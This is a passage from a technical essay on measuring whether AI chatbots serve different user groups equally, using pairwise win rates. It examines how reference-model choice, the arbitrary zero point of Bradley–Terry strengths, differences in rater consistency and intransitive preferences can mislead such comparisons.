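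When we compare models M and N within one group, the reference model R cancels out, because M's lead over R minus N's lead over R is M's lead over N. Zhang and Ranganath prove more generally that if Bradley–Terry holds, a model that achieves the highest possible win rate against one opponent also does so against every other opponent. But if preferences are circular, even the ranking within a group can depend on the opponent. The cancellation within groups may be why evaluators often choose the reference model for convenience. When we compare a model's lead over R between two groups, however, R cancels only if both groups value it equally.

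### A gap that changes sign

Suppose M is worth 1.0 to both groups, and an evaluator can choose either of two reference models, A and B.

| Reference model | Worth to G | Worth to H | M's win rate in G | M's win rate in H | Group gap (G minus H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 73% | 62% | +11 points |
| B | 1.0 | 0 | 50% | 73% | −23 points |

M serves groups G and H equally well, but an evaluator who used A as the reference model would report that M favours G, and one who used B would report that M favours H by twice as much. M's win rate among G's members is low against B because B is good for G, perhaps because its developers trained it on text by people like them. A developer trying to raise the lower of the two groups' win rates would work on M's answers to H if the reference model were A, and on its answers to G if it were B.

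A reference model can also hide a real difference. If M were worth 1.5 to G and 0.5 to H, it would win 62% of comparisons against B in both groups. The gap between groups would be zero, even though M would be worth one point more to G than to H.

### The missing zero point

The example assumes that M is worth 1.0 to both groups. Comparisons could not have established this, because the zero point of Bradley–Terry strengths is arbitrary. If we add 1 to every strength in group H alone, M is worth 2.0 to H, but all the win rates in the table stay the same. *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), which gives each cluster of users its own Bradley–Terry strengths, points out that comparisons determine each cluster's strengths only up to a constant. To say which group M serves better, we would need to know the difference between the two groups' constants.

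Böckenholt (2004), in *Comparative judgments as an alternative to ratings*, explains that comparative judgments cannot recover the scale origin, the zero point that would separate good options from bad ones. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, gives the example of two people who express the same preferences, though one likes all the items and the other dislikes them all. Likewise, two user groups could produce identical win rates even if one found every chatbot helpful and the other found them all useless.

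Pairwise comparisons don't set a zero point for strength, so analysts usually choose one. Cattelan illustrates this with 303 students at the Vienna University of Economics, who compared six business schools as places to spend a semester abroad. Stockholm was the least popular, so the analysis sets its strength to 0, which puts London, the most popular, at 0.98. The zero doesn't mean that the students saw no value in going to Stockholm. Someone who reads a gap between groups G and H as a difference in service is also choosing a zero, by setting the reference model's strength to 0 in both groups. This is a harmless convention within each group, but comparing the groups this way assumes that the reference model serves both equally well.

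Using the same reference model in both groups may not solve the problem. Cattelan notes that analysts can combine two separate comparison studies if at least one object appears in both. But a shared object links two scales only if it has the same worth on each, and groups with different tastes may value the same chatbot differently. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on training reward models, describes a similar problem with data that compare poems only with poems and code only with code, which offer no grounds for comparing a poem with a piece of code. For two groups, the missing comparison is between M's worth to a member of G and its worth to a member of H, and no rater can make that comparison.

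### Improvement and level

A win rate can show whether a change of model helped a group, though not how well the model serves that group. If the reference model R is the one the group used before, then s_G(M) − s_G(R) is the group's improvement, and the unknown constant cancels out.

Suppose the old model was worth 2.0 to G and 0 to H, and an update raises these values to 2.5 and 1.5. The new model beats the old one 62% of the time in G and 82% of the time in H. Both groups gained, and H gained more. But someone who read the gap in win rates as a measure of current service would conclude that the new model favours H, when it is still worth less to H (1.5) than to G (2.5). A developer trying to raise the lowest group win rate would work on G, even though G is already better served.

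If the update had instead raised both groups by 0.5, the new model would win 62% of the time in each. The gap in win rates would be zero, but H would be as far behind as before. Equal win rates against an old model mean that the update left any existing inequality unchanged.

In MaxMin-RLHF, Chakraborty and colleagues compared the trained model with the untrained base model, so the 2.22-point gap in win rates is a difference in how much the two groups gained from training. If the base model already wrote in a fairly friendly tone, the raters who wanted friendly answers had less to gain, and the raters who wanted unfriendly ones may have remained worse served despite similar win rates. The result is still useful to someone deciding whether to release the trained model, who would want to know whether either group preferred the base model.

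### Very weak and very strong reference models

A reference model that is worth the same to every group can still distort the gap between groups if it is much worse or much better than the tested model. In the next table, M is worth 1.0 to G and 0.5 to H, and each reference model is worth the same to both, so the whole gap comes from M.

| Worth of the reference model | M's win rate in G | M's win rate in H | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
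|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 99.3% | 98.9% | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| −1.5 | 92.4% | 88.1% | 4.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 56.2% | 43.8% | 12.4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 11.9% | 7.6% | 4.3 | 0.5 |
| 5.5 | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Win rates fall between 0% and 100%, so the gap between two groups shrinks as both their win rates approach the same limit. A developer could therefore report a small gap by choosing a reference model so weak that both groups' win rates are close to 100%.

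Converting the win rates to log-odds undoes the compression, as the last column shows. It also changes how some published results look. In Mukherjee and colleagues' test with a 5% minority, SharedRep-RLHF had a win rate of 25.32% and MaxMin had 4.93%. That gap of about 20 points is 1.88 in log-odds, about the same as the gap between win rates of 50% and 87%.

However, log-odds are much noisier when win rates are close to 0% or 100%. With 200 comparisons per group against the weakest reference model in the table, M would lose about 1.3 times in G and 2.2 times in H on average, so the estimated gap would depend on a difference of about one loss. If M won every comparison, its log-odds would be infinite. Cattelan describes two standard remedies. One penalises extreme estimates, and the other, published by Firth in 1993, reduces the bias of the estimates. For a single win rate, Firth's method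 amounts to adding half a win and half a loss. A model that won 200 out of 200 comparisons in one group and 20 out of 20 in another would then have log-odds of 5.99 and 3.71, a gap of 2.28 that would come entirely from the difference in sample size.

The conversion is also only as accurate as the Bradley–Terry model it relies on. It doesn't remove the earlier reversal either, since the gap in log-odds was +0.5 against A and −1.0 against B.

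Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, measured how much the strength of the reference model matters. They had five model judges compare every pair of 22 models on all 750 prompts of the Arena-Hard-v2.0 benchmark, a total of 866,250 comparisons. They then checked how closely a ranking based on a single reference model matched the ranking from all the pairs. With DeepSeek-v3 as the judge, the rank correlation was 0.96 for the best reference model, Gemma 3 27B, and 0.82 for the worst, o3, which was also the strongest model tested. The weakest models made poor references too. The choice of reference model affected agreement with human rankings at least as much as the choice of judge did.

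The strongest model, o3, did badly as the reference model because it beat all of its rivals on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and those prompts can't show which rival is better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a comparison informative if two tested models get different verdicts against the reference model. Only 45% of comparisons were informative with o3 as the reference, and even the best reference model on this measure, o3 Mini, reached just 61%. If one model wins 55% of the informative comparisons, distinguishing it from the other takes 617 of them. With o3 as the reference, that requires 1,372 prompts, nearly twice as many as the benchmark contains.

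They therefore recommend a reference model of middling strength among the models being tested, and found that ten prompts were enough to identify the least informative choices. They studied rankings of models rather than gaps between groups, but their advice also applies to those gaps if the evaluator runs the check separately in each group. A model that is middling for one group may be far ahead of its rivals for another, so the same difference between two models could look large in one group and negligible in the other.

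### Using several reference models

Because a single reference model can mislead, an evaluator can use several. In the example with A and B, the two gaps differ by 1.5 in log-odds, which shows that the groups disagree about how A compares with B. An evaluator who saw this difference would at least know not to attribute either gap to M alone.

Adding more reference models can't locate the zero point. Each one adds an equation for the gap, but it also adds an unknown, the difference between that model's worth to G and its worth to H. M has its own unknown, so k reference models give k equations with k + 1 unknowns. When analysts average the gaps over a large pool of opponents, they measure M against the average opponent and assume that this opponent serves both groups equally well.

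Using several reference models can support a relative claim. If the gap favours G against every plausible alternative, then M suits G better, relative to H, than any of those alternatives does. That would matter to a hospital choosing one chatbot for everyone from a shortlist of five. It still wouldn't show that patients in G get better help than patients in H, because all five chatbots might serve H better.

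### Using the model a group already has

Another option is to compare M with whatever each group uses now. Suppose G's members use B and H's members use A. M then wins 50% of comparisons in G and 62% in H, so H's members have a reason to switch and G's don't. These are probably the most useful figures for people deciding whether to adopt M. Don-Yehiya and colleagues similarly advise evaluators who have a natural point of comparison to use it, and not to draw conclusions about other pairs of models.

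These two figures come from comparisons with different opponents, so the difference between them is not a group gap in the sense used so far. It is also a poor guide to who needs help, because a high win rate can reflect how badly a group was served before. If a group's only current tool is a chatbot that barely handles their language, almost any new model would beat it, and the group's win rate might be 90%, while a group with an excellent tool might show 50%. Directing effort to the group with the lowest win rate would then pass over the group in most need. Some people use no AI model at all, and for them the fair comparison may be with a search engine or a relative who knows about tax.

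### Finding a zero point

To say how well a model serves each group, evaluators need an origin, meaning a fixed zero point on the preference scale. Cattelan notes that recovering the origin always takes further choice experiments, further assumptions, or both. Böckenholt presents three methods that may let researchers determine it.

One method, which goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, asks people to choose between bundles of options as well as single ones. Thurstone reported in *The Measurement of Value* that his laboratory had located the zero point of a utility scale by experiment and had shown that subjective values add up. Thurstone and Jones described the approach in 1957. Suppose the comparisons give strengths of 2 for one gift, 3 for another and 4 for the two together, all too high by the same unknown constant c. If the values add up, then (2 − c) + (3 − c) = 4 − c, so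 c is 1 and the gifts are worth 1 and 2.

In a test of AI models, raters might choose between one model's help with a tax form and another model's help with both a cover letter and a recipe. The tasks would have to be unrelated, because a second answer to the same question adds little once the user has read the first. The number of choices would also grow quickly, and each group would need enough of them to estimate its own constant.

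Health researchers often fix the scale with outside reference points. Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt (2008), in *Modeling Subjective Health Outcomes*, explain that an analyst can set death to 0 and perfect health to 1, and place every other state of health relative to them. For chatbots, the nearest equivalent to zero is probably getting no answer, so raters could be allowed to reject both answers. But getting no answer is worse for someone who can't afford a lawyer than for someone who has one, so this zero may not mean the same thing in both groups. Some raters might also reject both answers every time, or never do so. Gensler (2012) found, in a simulation and two field studies of consumer choice, that people who always or never chose to buy nothing reduced the validity of estimates of what consumers would pay. If such people were more common in one group, they could create a difference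 between groups that had nothing to do with the models.

Extra assumptions can sometimes replace extra questions. *On the information obtainable from comparative judgments*, a 2022 thesis, concludes that personality tests built from comparisons can measure a person's traits accurately enough for individual diagnosis. The statistical models used for such tests depend on the assumption that each statement relates to a trait in the same way for every respondent. A similar model for chatbots would require assuming, for example, that a more detailed answer is worth the same to both groups. If the groups might want different things, that assumption presupposes an answer to the question under investigation.

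### Asking whether an answer is acceptable

The simplest addition is to ask raters whether each answer is good enough, as well as which one they prefer. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, show mathematically how much such labels can add. In their model, the value of an answer varies around an average r with a spread s, following a normal distribution. Comparisons alone fix neither the level of r nor the common scale of r and s. Two yes-or-no labels for each answer, saying whether its value exceeds a lower threshold t₁ and an upper threshold t₂, are enough to fix both:

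s = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = t₁ + s × z₁

Here z₁ and z₂ are the normal-distribution scores for the shares of answers above each threshold. The scale puts the lower threshold, "acceptable", at 0 and the upper one, "good", at 1. If 84% of G's raters call an answer acceptable and 50% call it good, then z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so the answer's average value for G is 1.0. If the shares in H are 69% and 31%, the scores are 0.5 and −0.5, and the average value is 0.5. The spread is 1 in both groups. The average is higher in G, and no reference model can reverse that difference.

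However, the thresholds for these labels have to come from people's own standards or from a fixed requirement. Fang and colleagues had no suitable human labels, so they built theirs from the scores of other reward models and model judges. They subtracted the average score and set the thresholds at fixed percentiles of the result. This works for training a better reward model, which was their purpose. But if an evaluator used the same procedure separately in each group, the same share of answers would always pass in both, even if one group's answers were all excellent and the other's were all poor.

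A version of the original problem returns when groups have different standards for what is acceptable. In a Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a member of G accepts M's answer depends on s_G(M) − t_G, where the group's standard, t_G, replaces the reference model's score in the win-rate formula. If M is worth 1.0 to both groups, and G accepts anything above 0 while H accepts only what is above 0.5, then 73% of G and 62% of H will call the answer acceptable. These are the same as the win rates against reference model A. The meta-analysis *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (2025) gives people's different interpretations of absolute scores as a reason for using comparisons. A group used to poor service might also accept worse answers, and so appear better served than it is.

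Comparisons also tend to reveal more about a person's preferences than ratings do when two options are close, as Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt (2005) explain in *Structural Equation Modeling of Paired-Comparison and Ranking Data*. But they can produce a winner even when the answers are about equally good. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compared pairs of answers and also scored each answer out of 10. The average difference in score was 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, and neither judge scored one set of answers significantly higher overall. Both still picked winners, and where the scores were nearly equal, the winner often changed when the same judge repeated the comparison.

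Collecting both kinds of judgment therefore makes sense. After choosing a winner, each rater could say whether both answers, one or neither would have been good enough to use. Two groups could each have a 50% win rate even though G's raters accept both answers in most comparisons and H's raters usually accept neither. Groups may have different standards for what is good enough, so evaluators could tie the extra question to something they can check, such as whether the code ran or whether the rater could send the letter without rewriting it.

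## Groups that choose less consistently

In the examples so far, both groups choose equally consistently. If one group picks the better response less reliably for the same difference in quality, its win rates will be closer to 50%. The groups' win rates can then differ even when both benefit equally from a model.

### Why noise pulls a win rate towards 50%

Suppose 80% of a group's members would pick model M over the reference model R if they read both answers carefully, but a quarter of the group's votes are careless clicks that split evenly between the two models. M's win rate is then 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 50% = 72.5%. More careless clicks would move the win rate closer to 50% but never below it.

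To allow for this in the Bradley–Terry formula, we can multiply the difference in strength by a consistency factor c for each group:

P(M beats R in group G) = 1 / (1 + exp(−c_G × (s_G(M) − s_G(R))))

Members choose at random when c is 0 and nearly always pick the better model when c is large. Gölz and colleagues use β in the same way, but they assume it is the same for everyone.

| M's advantage over R in both groups | Win rate at consistency 1.5 | Win rate at consistency 0.5 | Gap |
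|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 82% | 62% | +20 points |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| −1 | 18% | 38% | −20 points |

M serves the two groups equally well in every row. But a developer trying to raise the lowest win rate would work on the less consistent group if M were better than R, and on the more consistent group if M were worse. Inconsistent choices can also give the group that benefits more a lower win rate. If M's advantage were 2 in the less consistent group and 1 in the other, the win rates would be 73% and 82%.

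Votes on one pair of models can't separate a group's consistency from the size of the advantage it sees, because the win rate depends only on the product of the two. A win rate of 62% could come from an advantage of 1 and a consistency of 0.5, or from an advantage of 0.5 and a consistency of 1. Collecting more votes would make the estimate of the win rate more precise, but it wouldn't show which combination is right.

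Adding models does not solve the problem by itself, because doubling every strength and halving the consistency leaves all the win rates unchanged. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), a paper on personalising language models, avoids this by requiring each user's weights on different rewards to add up to one. An analyst can then estimate consistency separately, as long as the answers differ in enough ways. But in a comparison between groups, requiring this means assuming that everyone has the same total at stake, which is part of what we want to find out.

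### Where inconsistency comes from

Some of the inconsistency comes from individuals who would answer differently on another day. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of AI answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer as before in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called their preferred answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better".

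If each person had a fixed chance of picking their usual favourite, 68% agreement would imply a chance of about 80%, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. By this rough estimate, a model that every member of a group preferred would win only about 80% of its comparisons. Ten people are too few to show whether groups differ in how consistently they choose.

Members of a group can also disagree, even if each one is perfectly consistent. Suppose M's advantage follows a normal distribution with a mean of 1 in both groups and a standard deviation of 0.5 in G and 3 in H. M would win 98% of comparisons in G and 63% in H. As Fang and colleagues point out, a Bradley–Terry model can represent disagreement only by shrinking the difference in strength between two answers. H would therefore look like a group with a weak preference. An analyst shouldn't simply correct for this disagreement, because 37% of H's members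 really are worse off with M.

People who have never used a chatbot, or who are reading in a second language, may miss differences between responses that would matter to them. Their votes will then split almost evenly, though they might gain as much from the better model as anyone else. Practice should move their win rates away from 50%, but it would do little if the votes were split because people in the group really disagreed. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, a paper on consumer choice, allows for both possibilities by letting people differ in their tastes and in how random their choices are.

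Existing data rarely show which of these explains a group's inconsistency. Older HUMAINE participants, for example, chose "tie" more often, which could reflect unfamiliarity or real indifference. When a language model votes on a group's behalf, its errors add noise unrelated to the group's members.

### Indifference and division

A 50% win rate can come from a group that is indifferent between R and M or from one that is evenly divided. Switching everyone from R to M would make no difference to the indifferent group but would harm half of the divided one. An evaluator can tell the two apart by asking the same people to judge the same pair twice. If each group has 100 members, and those in the divided group pick their own favourite 95% of the time, about 90 of them should make the same choice twice, compared with about 50 in an indifferent group that chooses at random. This assumes each person's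 two choices are independent.

| Group | Chose M twice | Chose each model once | Chose R twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Divided | 45 | 10 | 45 |

The variance of the members' individual chances of choosing M equals the share who chose M twice minus the square of the win rate. For the indifferent group this is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, so everyone has the same chance. For the divided group it is about 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.20, so members' chances typically differ from the group's 50% by about 45 points. The calculation fails if people remember their first choice and repeat it, so the two judgments should be some days apart.

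Recovering a group's full mix of tastes is harder. Two comparisons per person can be enough under the conditions that Halpern and colleagues describe. But the survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that pairwise choices from a mixed population cannot identify hidden types of annotator, and that identifying them requires rankings of three or more answers. An evaluator who only wants to know whether a group is divided over M and R doesn't need the full mix.

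Disagreement between raters is often mild. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people judged the same 120 pairs of answers, and the researchers kept the votes of five. In 63% of the disagreements among those five, one rater called a tie and the other picked a side. When both picked a side, they usually picked the same one. This looks more like raters being partly indifferent than divided. But the researchers dropped the sixth rater for agreeing less with the others, and if that person simply had different tastes, dropping them removed some of the division from the data.

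### The same problem in statistics

Researchers who study consumer choice have known about this for decades. In a 1993 paper in the *Journal of Marketing Research*, Swait and Louviere showed how to compare two sets of choices that may differ in consistency, which they call scale. Their test rescales one dataset relative to the other, then checks whether a single set of preferences fits both. Without rescaling, a company might conclude that two groups of customers differ in how much they care about price when one group just chooses less consistently.

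Allison (1999), in *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, brought the problem to sociologists' attention with an example about 301 male and 177 female biochemists. The data recorded whether each person was promoted in each year they were an assistant professor. Each additional published article raised the odds of promotion by about 8% for men and 4% for women, a statistically significant difference, so men appeared to get twice the reward for the same work.

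Allison offered another explanation, in which promotion depends on a hidden propensity made up of measured factors, such as articles, and unmeasured factors that act as noise. The analysis can only estimate each factor's effect divided by the amount of noise. If women's careers varied more for unmeasured reasons, all the estimated effects for women would shrink, even if an article helped men and women equally. All the estimates for women were smaller, at 25% to 86% of the men's. In the chatbot comparison, the effect of an article corresponds to M's advantage, and the noise corresponds to a group's inconsistency.

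When Allison assumed that the true effects were equal and let the noise differ, its estimated standard deviation was 26% lower for men. With that adjustment, the difference in the effect of articles was no longer significant. (Allison used a reduced set of variables and warned readers not to draw conclusions about biochemists from the example.)

A little extra noise in one group can create a false difference. In *Confounded Coefficients* (2004), Hoetker simulated pairs of groups in which a factor had the same effect. When both groups had equal noise, a standard test showed a difference in 55 of 1,000 datasets, about as many as chance would produce. When one group had 1.2 times as much noise as the other, the count rose to 223, and at 1.4 times it rose to 681.

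### When the probability is the question

Kuha and Mills (2017), in *On Group Comparisons with Logistic Regression Models*, reply that most researchers can ignore the problem because it affects only those who want to measure the hidden propensity behind an outcome. If a treatment raises the chance of success from 20% to 60% in one group and from 50% to 80% in another, the first group's chance rises by more, whatever the underlying propensities. Kuha and Mills looked at 84 articles with yes-or-no outcomes that cited this literature and found that an underlying variable could plausibly have been of interest in only 17% of them.

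This reply works for a group gap if we read it literally. If M wins 82% of comparisons in G and 62% in H, then G's members chose M more often, and a company that wants to predict which model people will pick has no reason to correct the figures for noise. But a claim about fairness usually concerns how much better off each group is, which is hidden. Kuha and Mills themselves note that the hidden variable can be the real subject in economists' models of choice between two products, where it is the difference in utility. The 20-point gap is therefore doubtful evidence that G benefits more from M, even though it is sound evidence about choices.

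### Correcting for consistency

Allison's correction belongs to a wider family called heterogeneous-choice models. They have one equation for the advantage and another for the amount of noise, σ, which is the inverse of consistency:

P(M beats R) = 1 / (1 + exp(−advantage / σ))

An analyst could let σ depend on a rater's group, their experience with chatbots or the topic of the question. Williams (2009), in *Using Heterogeneous Choice Models to Compare Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, recommends this broader approach and argues that Allison's version "can have serious problems" and should not be used routinely.

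One problem is that the noise may not depend on the group at all. In *Estimating Heterogeneous Choice Models with Stata* (2007), Williams used a selection procedure to find which variables affected the noise in the biochemists' data, and the result was the number of articles rather than sex. Williams also warns that a wrong equation for the noise can be worse than none. In a later teaching handout, *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, Williams allows the benefit of each extra article to level off, and the difference between the sexes almost disappears without any adjustment for noise. A chatbot evaluation could go wrong in the same way. If older people asked more questions that both chatbots answer well, their win rates would be close to 50%, and an analyst whose statistical model let noise depend only on age would mistake this for inconsistency.

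Even a well-specified model can't distinguish a group whose choices are noisier from one that gains less from everything. Williams (2010), in *Fitting heterogeneous choice models with oglm*, points out that a different model fits the biochemists' data equally well and gives the same 26%, but in that model the figure means that every factor has a 26% smaller effect for women. Allison acknowledges that the test cannot detect such a difference, however large the sample. This is a serious limitation for fairness, because an evaluator would want to find a group that gains less from every model.

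Ratios avoid part of the problem, as Hoetker notes, because the noise cancels out. Suppose A and B beat R by 1.5 and 0.75 in log-odds in group G, and by 0.5 and 0.25 in group H. A's lead over R is twice B's in both groups, so a difference in consistency alone could explain why the leads are smaller in H. If A's lead in H were 0.25 and B's were 0.5, the groups would have to differ in their tastes. Comparing ratios takes a lot of data, though. With 1,000 observations, Hoetker's test detected a 20% difference in a ratio in only 614 of 1,000 simulated datasets.

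Repeated judgments are most useful for detecting division, because they show whether a group's 62% comes from mixed feelings or opposing camps. They don't show whether one person who picks M 62% of the time does so because of a small advantage or a lot of noise. To separate those explanations, an evaluator needs at least one difference that both groups value equally. Suppose raters compare a correct medicine dose with a dangerous one, and 95% of G's votes but only 73% of H's go to the correct answer. The log-odds are about 3 and 1, so H is a third as consistent on this question. If that ratio held for other questions, M's win rates of 82% in G and 62% in H would imply equal advantages. It may not hold, because people who miss a wrong dose may still judge tone or clarity well.

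Assuming that groups agree about everything would be riskier. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes models that assume all annotators share the same underlying scores and estimate a consistency factor for each annotator. A negative factor marks someone who systematically reports the opposite of what those scores imply. If applied to MaxMin-RLHF's raters, such a model could treat the people who wanted unfriendly answers as unreliable and reverse their votes.

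Kuha and Mills object that all such corrections only move the assumptions from one part of the model to another. They advise anyone who needs the hidden quantity to measure it better, with at least three separate indicators, at least two of which must work the same way in both groups. For a chatbot, these could be the vote, whether the person could use the answer without changes, and whether they finished the task. If H's members voted for M less often than G's but finished just as many extra tasks with it, the gap in votes would more likely be due to inconsistent voting than to a smaller benefit.

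## When preferences do not form a ranking

The Bradley–Terry formula, with or without a consistency factor, gives each model one strength per group, so it can describe only groups whose preferences rank the models from best to worst. Some groups have no such ranking because their preferences are intransitive, meaning that they prefer A to B and B to C but do not prefer A to C. In the simplest case, a cycle, they prefer C to A.

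### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

Because people's choices vary, theorists define transitivity with probabilities. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A beats C at least half the time. Under the same conditions, strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least as often as the higher of the other two win rates, and a moderate version uses the lower of the two. The Bradley–Terry model is stricter than all three because it fixes the exact rate. In Zhang and Ranganath's example, A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, so under Bradley–Terry A must beat C about 78% of the time.

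| Condition | A's win rate against C |
|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | at least 50% |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | at least 60% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | at least 70% |
| Bradley–Terry | 77.8% |

The weak condition rules out cycles, but a group's ranking can still depend on the choice of reference model. Suppose A beats B 55% of the time, B beats the reference model R 70% of the time, and A beats R 60% of the time. There is no cycle, and A beats both other models, but an evaluator who looked only at win rates against R would rank B above A. Strong stochastic transitivity prevents this because it implies that if A beats B, then A does at least as well as B against every other model.

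Human votes on AI models sometimes break all these conditions. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) lists examples from a set of Chatbot Arena votes. Votes among three early open models, RWKV-4-Raven-14B, chatglm-6b and gpt4all-13b-snoozy, violated even the weak condition. One model in the data still beat each of the others, so there was a clear winner but no consistent ranking below it. Chance may account for some of the violations, since these are observed frequencies.

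### A cycle among consistent people

A group's preferences can form a cycle even if every member has a fixed ranking and follows it perfectly. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. Suppose a group consists of three equal factions choosing among options A, B and C. The first faction ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two thirds of the group then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

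| Faction | Ranking | A or B | B or C | A or C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| 2 | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| 3 | C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Group's choice | none | A, 67% | B, 67% | C, 67% |

Model A wins 67% of the group's comparisons against B and 33% against C, so no single win rate describes how well A serves the group. Each model is the first choice of one faction, the second choice of another and the last choice of the third. If a first choice is worth the same to every faction, and so are a second and a third, all three models provide the same average benefit.

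Every choice of reference model also gives the wrong order for the other two. Against B, for example, A wins 67% of comparisons and C wins 33%, so A seems better than C, although the group prefers C to A. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to all three pairs would give A, B and C equal strengths and predict a 50% win rate for each pair, which is wrong by 17 percentage points.

The factions don't have to be the same size. With these three rankings, the cycle holds as long as no faction has a majority. If the factions make up 40%, 35% and 25% of the group, A beats B 65% of the time, B beats C 75% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. However, members with other rankings can break the cycle.

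Cycles become more likely as the number of options grows. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves this for randomly generated preferences by dividing the options into separate sets of three, each of which has at least a fixed chance of containing a cycle. If three people rank three models at random, that chance is 12 in 216, or 5.6%. With 20 models there are six separate sets of three, so the chance of at least one cycle is 29% or more. Real people's tastes overlap, which should make cycles rarer than this.

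Differences between prompts can produce a cycle just as factions can. One person might rank A, B and C in that order on coding questions, B, C and A on letters, and C, A and B on mathematics. If she asks all three kinds equally often, her overall win rates will form the same cycle, and reporting them by topic would remove the cycle. Likewise, if the three factions were three age groups, the cycle would exist among users as a whole but not within any age group.

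### Cycles within one person

People have disputed for much longer whether one person's preferences can be circular on a single question. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, described a rule that looks sensible but produces cycles. An employer picks the applicant with the higher intelligence score, unless the two scores are so close that the difference may be an error in the test, in which case the employer picks the more experienced applicant.

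A rater could compare AI answers in the same way, choosing the more accurate answer if the difference in accuracy is noticeable and the better-written one if it isn't. Suppose the rater notices only differences of more than one point.

| Answer | Accuracy | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 6 |
| Y | 3 | 4 |
| Z | 4 | 2 |

A rater might prefer answer X to Y and Y to Z for the writing, but prefer Z to X for accuracy. If accuracy is what helps this rater, Z is the best answer and X is the worst, so two of the three votes favor the less helpful answer.

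Tversky tested for such cycles with five gambles, ranging from a 7-in-24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11-in-24 chance of winning $4.00. Participants saw the chances as sectors of a disc, so small differences were hard to judge. After a preliminary session with 18 Harvard students, Tversky kept the eight who had mostly chosen the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles but the better odds when comparing the two extremes. Each of them then chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity. One chose the larger prize 75% to 85% of the time when comparing neighbours, but only 15% of the time when comparing the extremes.

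The main challenge came from *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011), which describes a student who offers his adviser a choice of two meeting places each time they meet. Over many meetings, she picks the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two-thirds of the time. She always picks the place nearer to where she is teaching, which is a different building each day, so her choices only look irrational. Each of her three teaching days corresponds to one of the three factions.

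Regenwetter and colleagues therefore use a different test. If every choice comes from some ranking, even one that changes from day to day, then:

P(A beats B) + P(B beats C) − P(A beats C) ≤ 1

The reason is that any ranking with A above B and B above C also has A above C. The probability of choosing A over C must therefore be at least the probability of choosing A over B plus the probability of choosing B over C, minus 1. The adviser passes this test with 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is exactly the maximum allowed. Someone who chose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time would fail, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, even though those choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity.

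Six of Tversky's eight participants exceeded the limit somewhere, but only one did so by more than chance could explain. Regenwetter and colleagues repeated the experiment with three sets of gambles and 18 students, who were not selected for likely cycles. Of the 54 resulting sets of choices, two exceeded the limit by more than chance could explain, both from the same student. The other 52 contained from 0 to 55 intransitive triples, so counting these triples was a poor guide to whether someone's preferences were really circular.

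Researchers still disagree about whether observed violations of transitivity reflect real preferences. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, questioned the assumption that people draw a new ranking for each choice, and contrasted it with a model in which preferences stay fixed within a block of trials but people make random errors. *Risky decision making*, a 2016 paper, notes that several attempts to replicate Tversky's pattern had failed. But Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, reanalysed Tversky's data and four replications, and found that a model that predicts violations of weak stochastic transitivity fitted best for two-thirds of the participants for whom their models made predictions. They also report that earlier analyses of these data had found strong evidence against the changing-rankings explanation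 for about a quarter of participants. Alos Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) used response times to separate preferences from noise in two other datasets, and concluded that a substantial share of the violations was genuine.

A minority of people probably have circular preferences in some situations. But researchers designed Tversky's gambles to produce cycles, so they are a poor guide to how common cycles are elsewhere. *Ordering motivation and Likert scale ratings* used a less contrived task, in which 252 people compared statements about motivation. In that task, 8% of triples were intransitive, and all of these came from about a third of the participants. For age, height and weight, which have a clear correct order, the average was 2.6%.

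### Language models as judges

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of intransitivity in AI evaluation. It compared 20 models on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, with GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges. Each judge compared every pair of answers twice in each order, and the researchers averaged its stated probabilities of preferring each answer.

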